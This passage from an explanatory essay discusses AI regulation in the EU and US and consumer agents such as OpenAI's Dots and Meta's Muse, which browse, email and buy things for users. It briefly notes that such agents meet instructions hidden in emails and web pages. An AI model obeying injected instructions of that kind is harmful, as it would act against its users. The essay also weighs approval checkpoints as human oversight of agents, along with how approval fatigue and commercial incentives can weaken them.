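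The European Commission has some power to enforce the Act. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) that the Commission gained the power that month to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. The United States relies more on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

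### Agents sold on their access

Meanwhile, companies are selling agents that can do more. OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, 2026. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), a Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects, and can start these tasks without being asked. Meta's competing agent, Muse, attracted more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

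The computer assistant that Mateusz describes would have limited and closely supervised communication with the internet. For a Dot, that communication is much of what the customer pays for. An agent that could not send email or spend money would be safer, but the user would have to do those parts of the job.

These agents can have wide access without making long plans or having bad objectives. Booking a restaurant takes a few steps, and an agent can send an invitation without working out how to influence the guest. But wide access exposes the agent to instructions that other people have hidden in emails and web pages.

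Developers could let an agent keep its access but limit how long it acts alone, for example by making it ask for approval before each purchase or after a certain number of actions. This would apply Osogami's measure without a law and let the user oversee the agent, although someone who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Companies also have a commercial reason to make their agents ask less often than competitors' agents do, because fewer requests can make a product more convenient.
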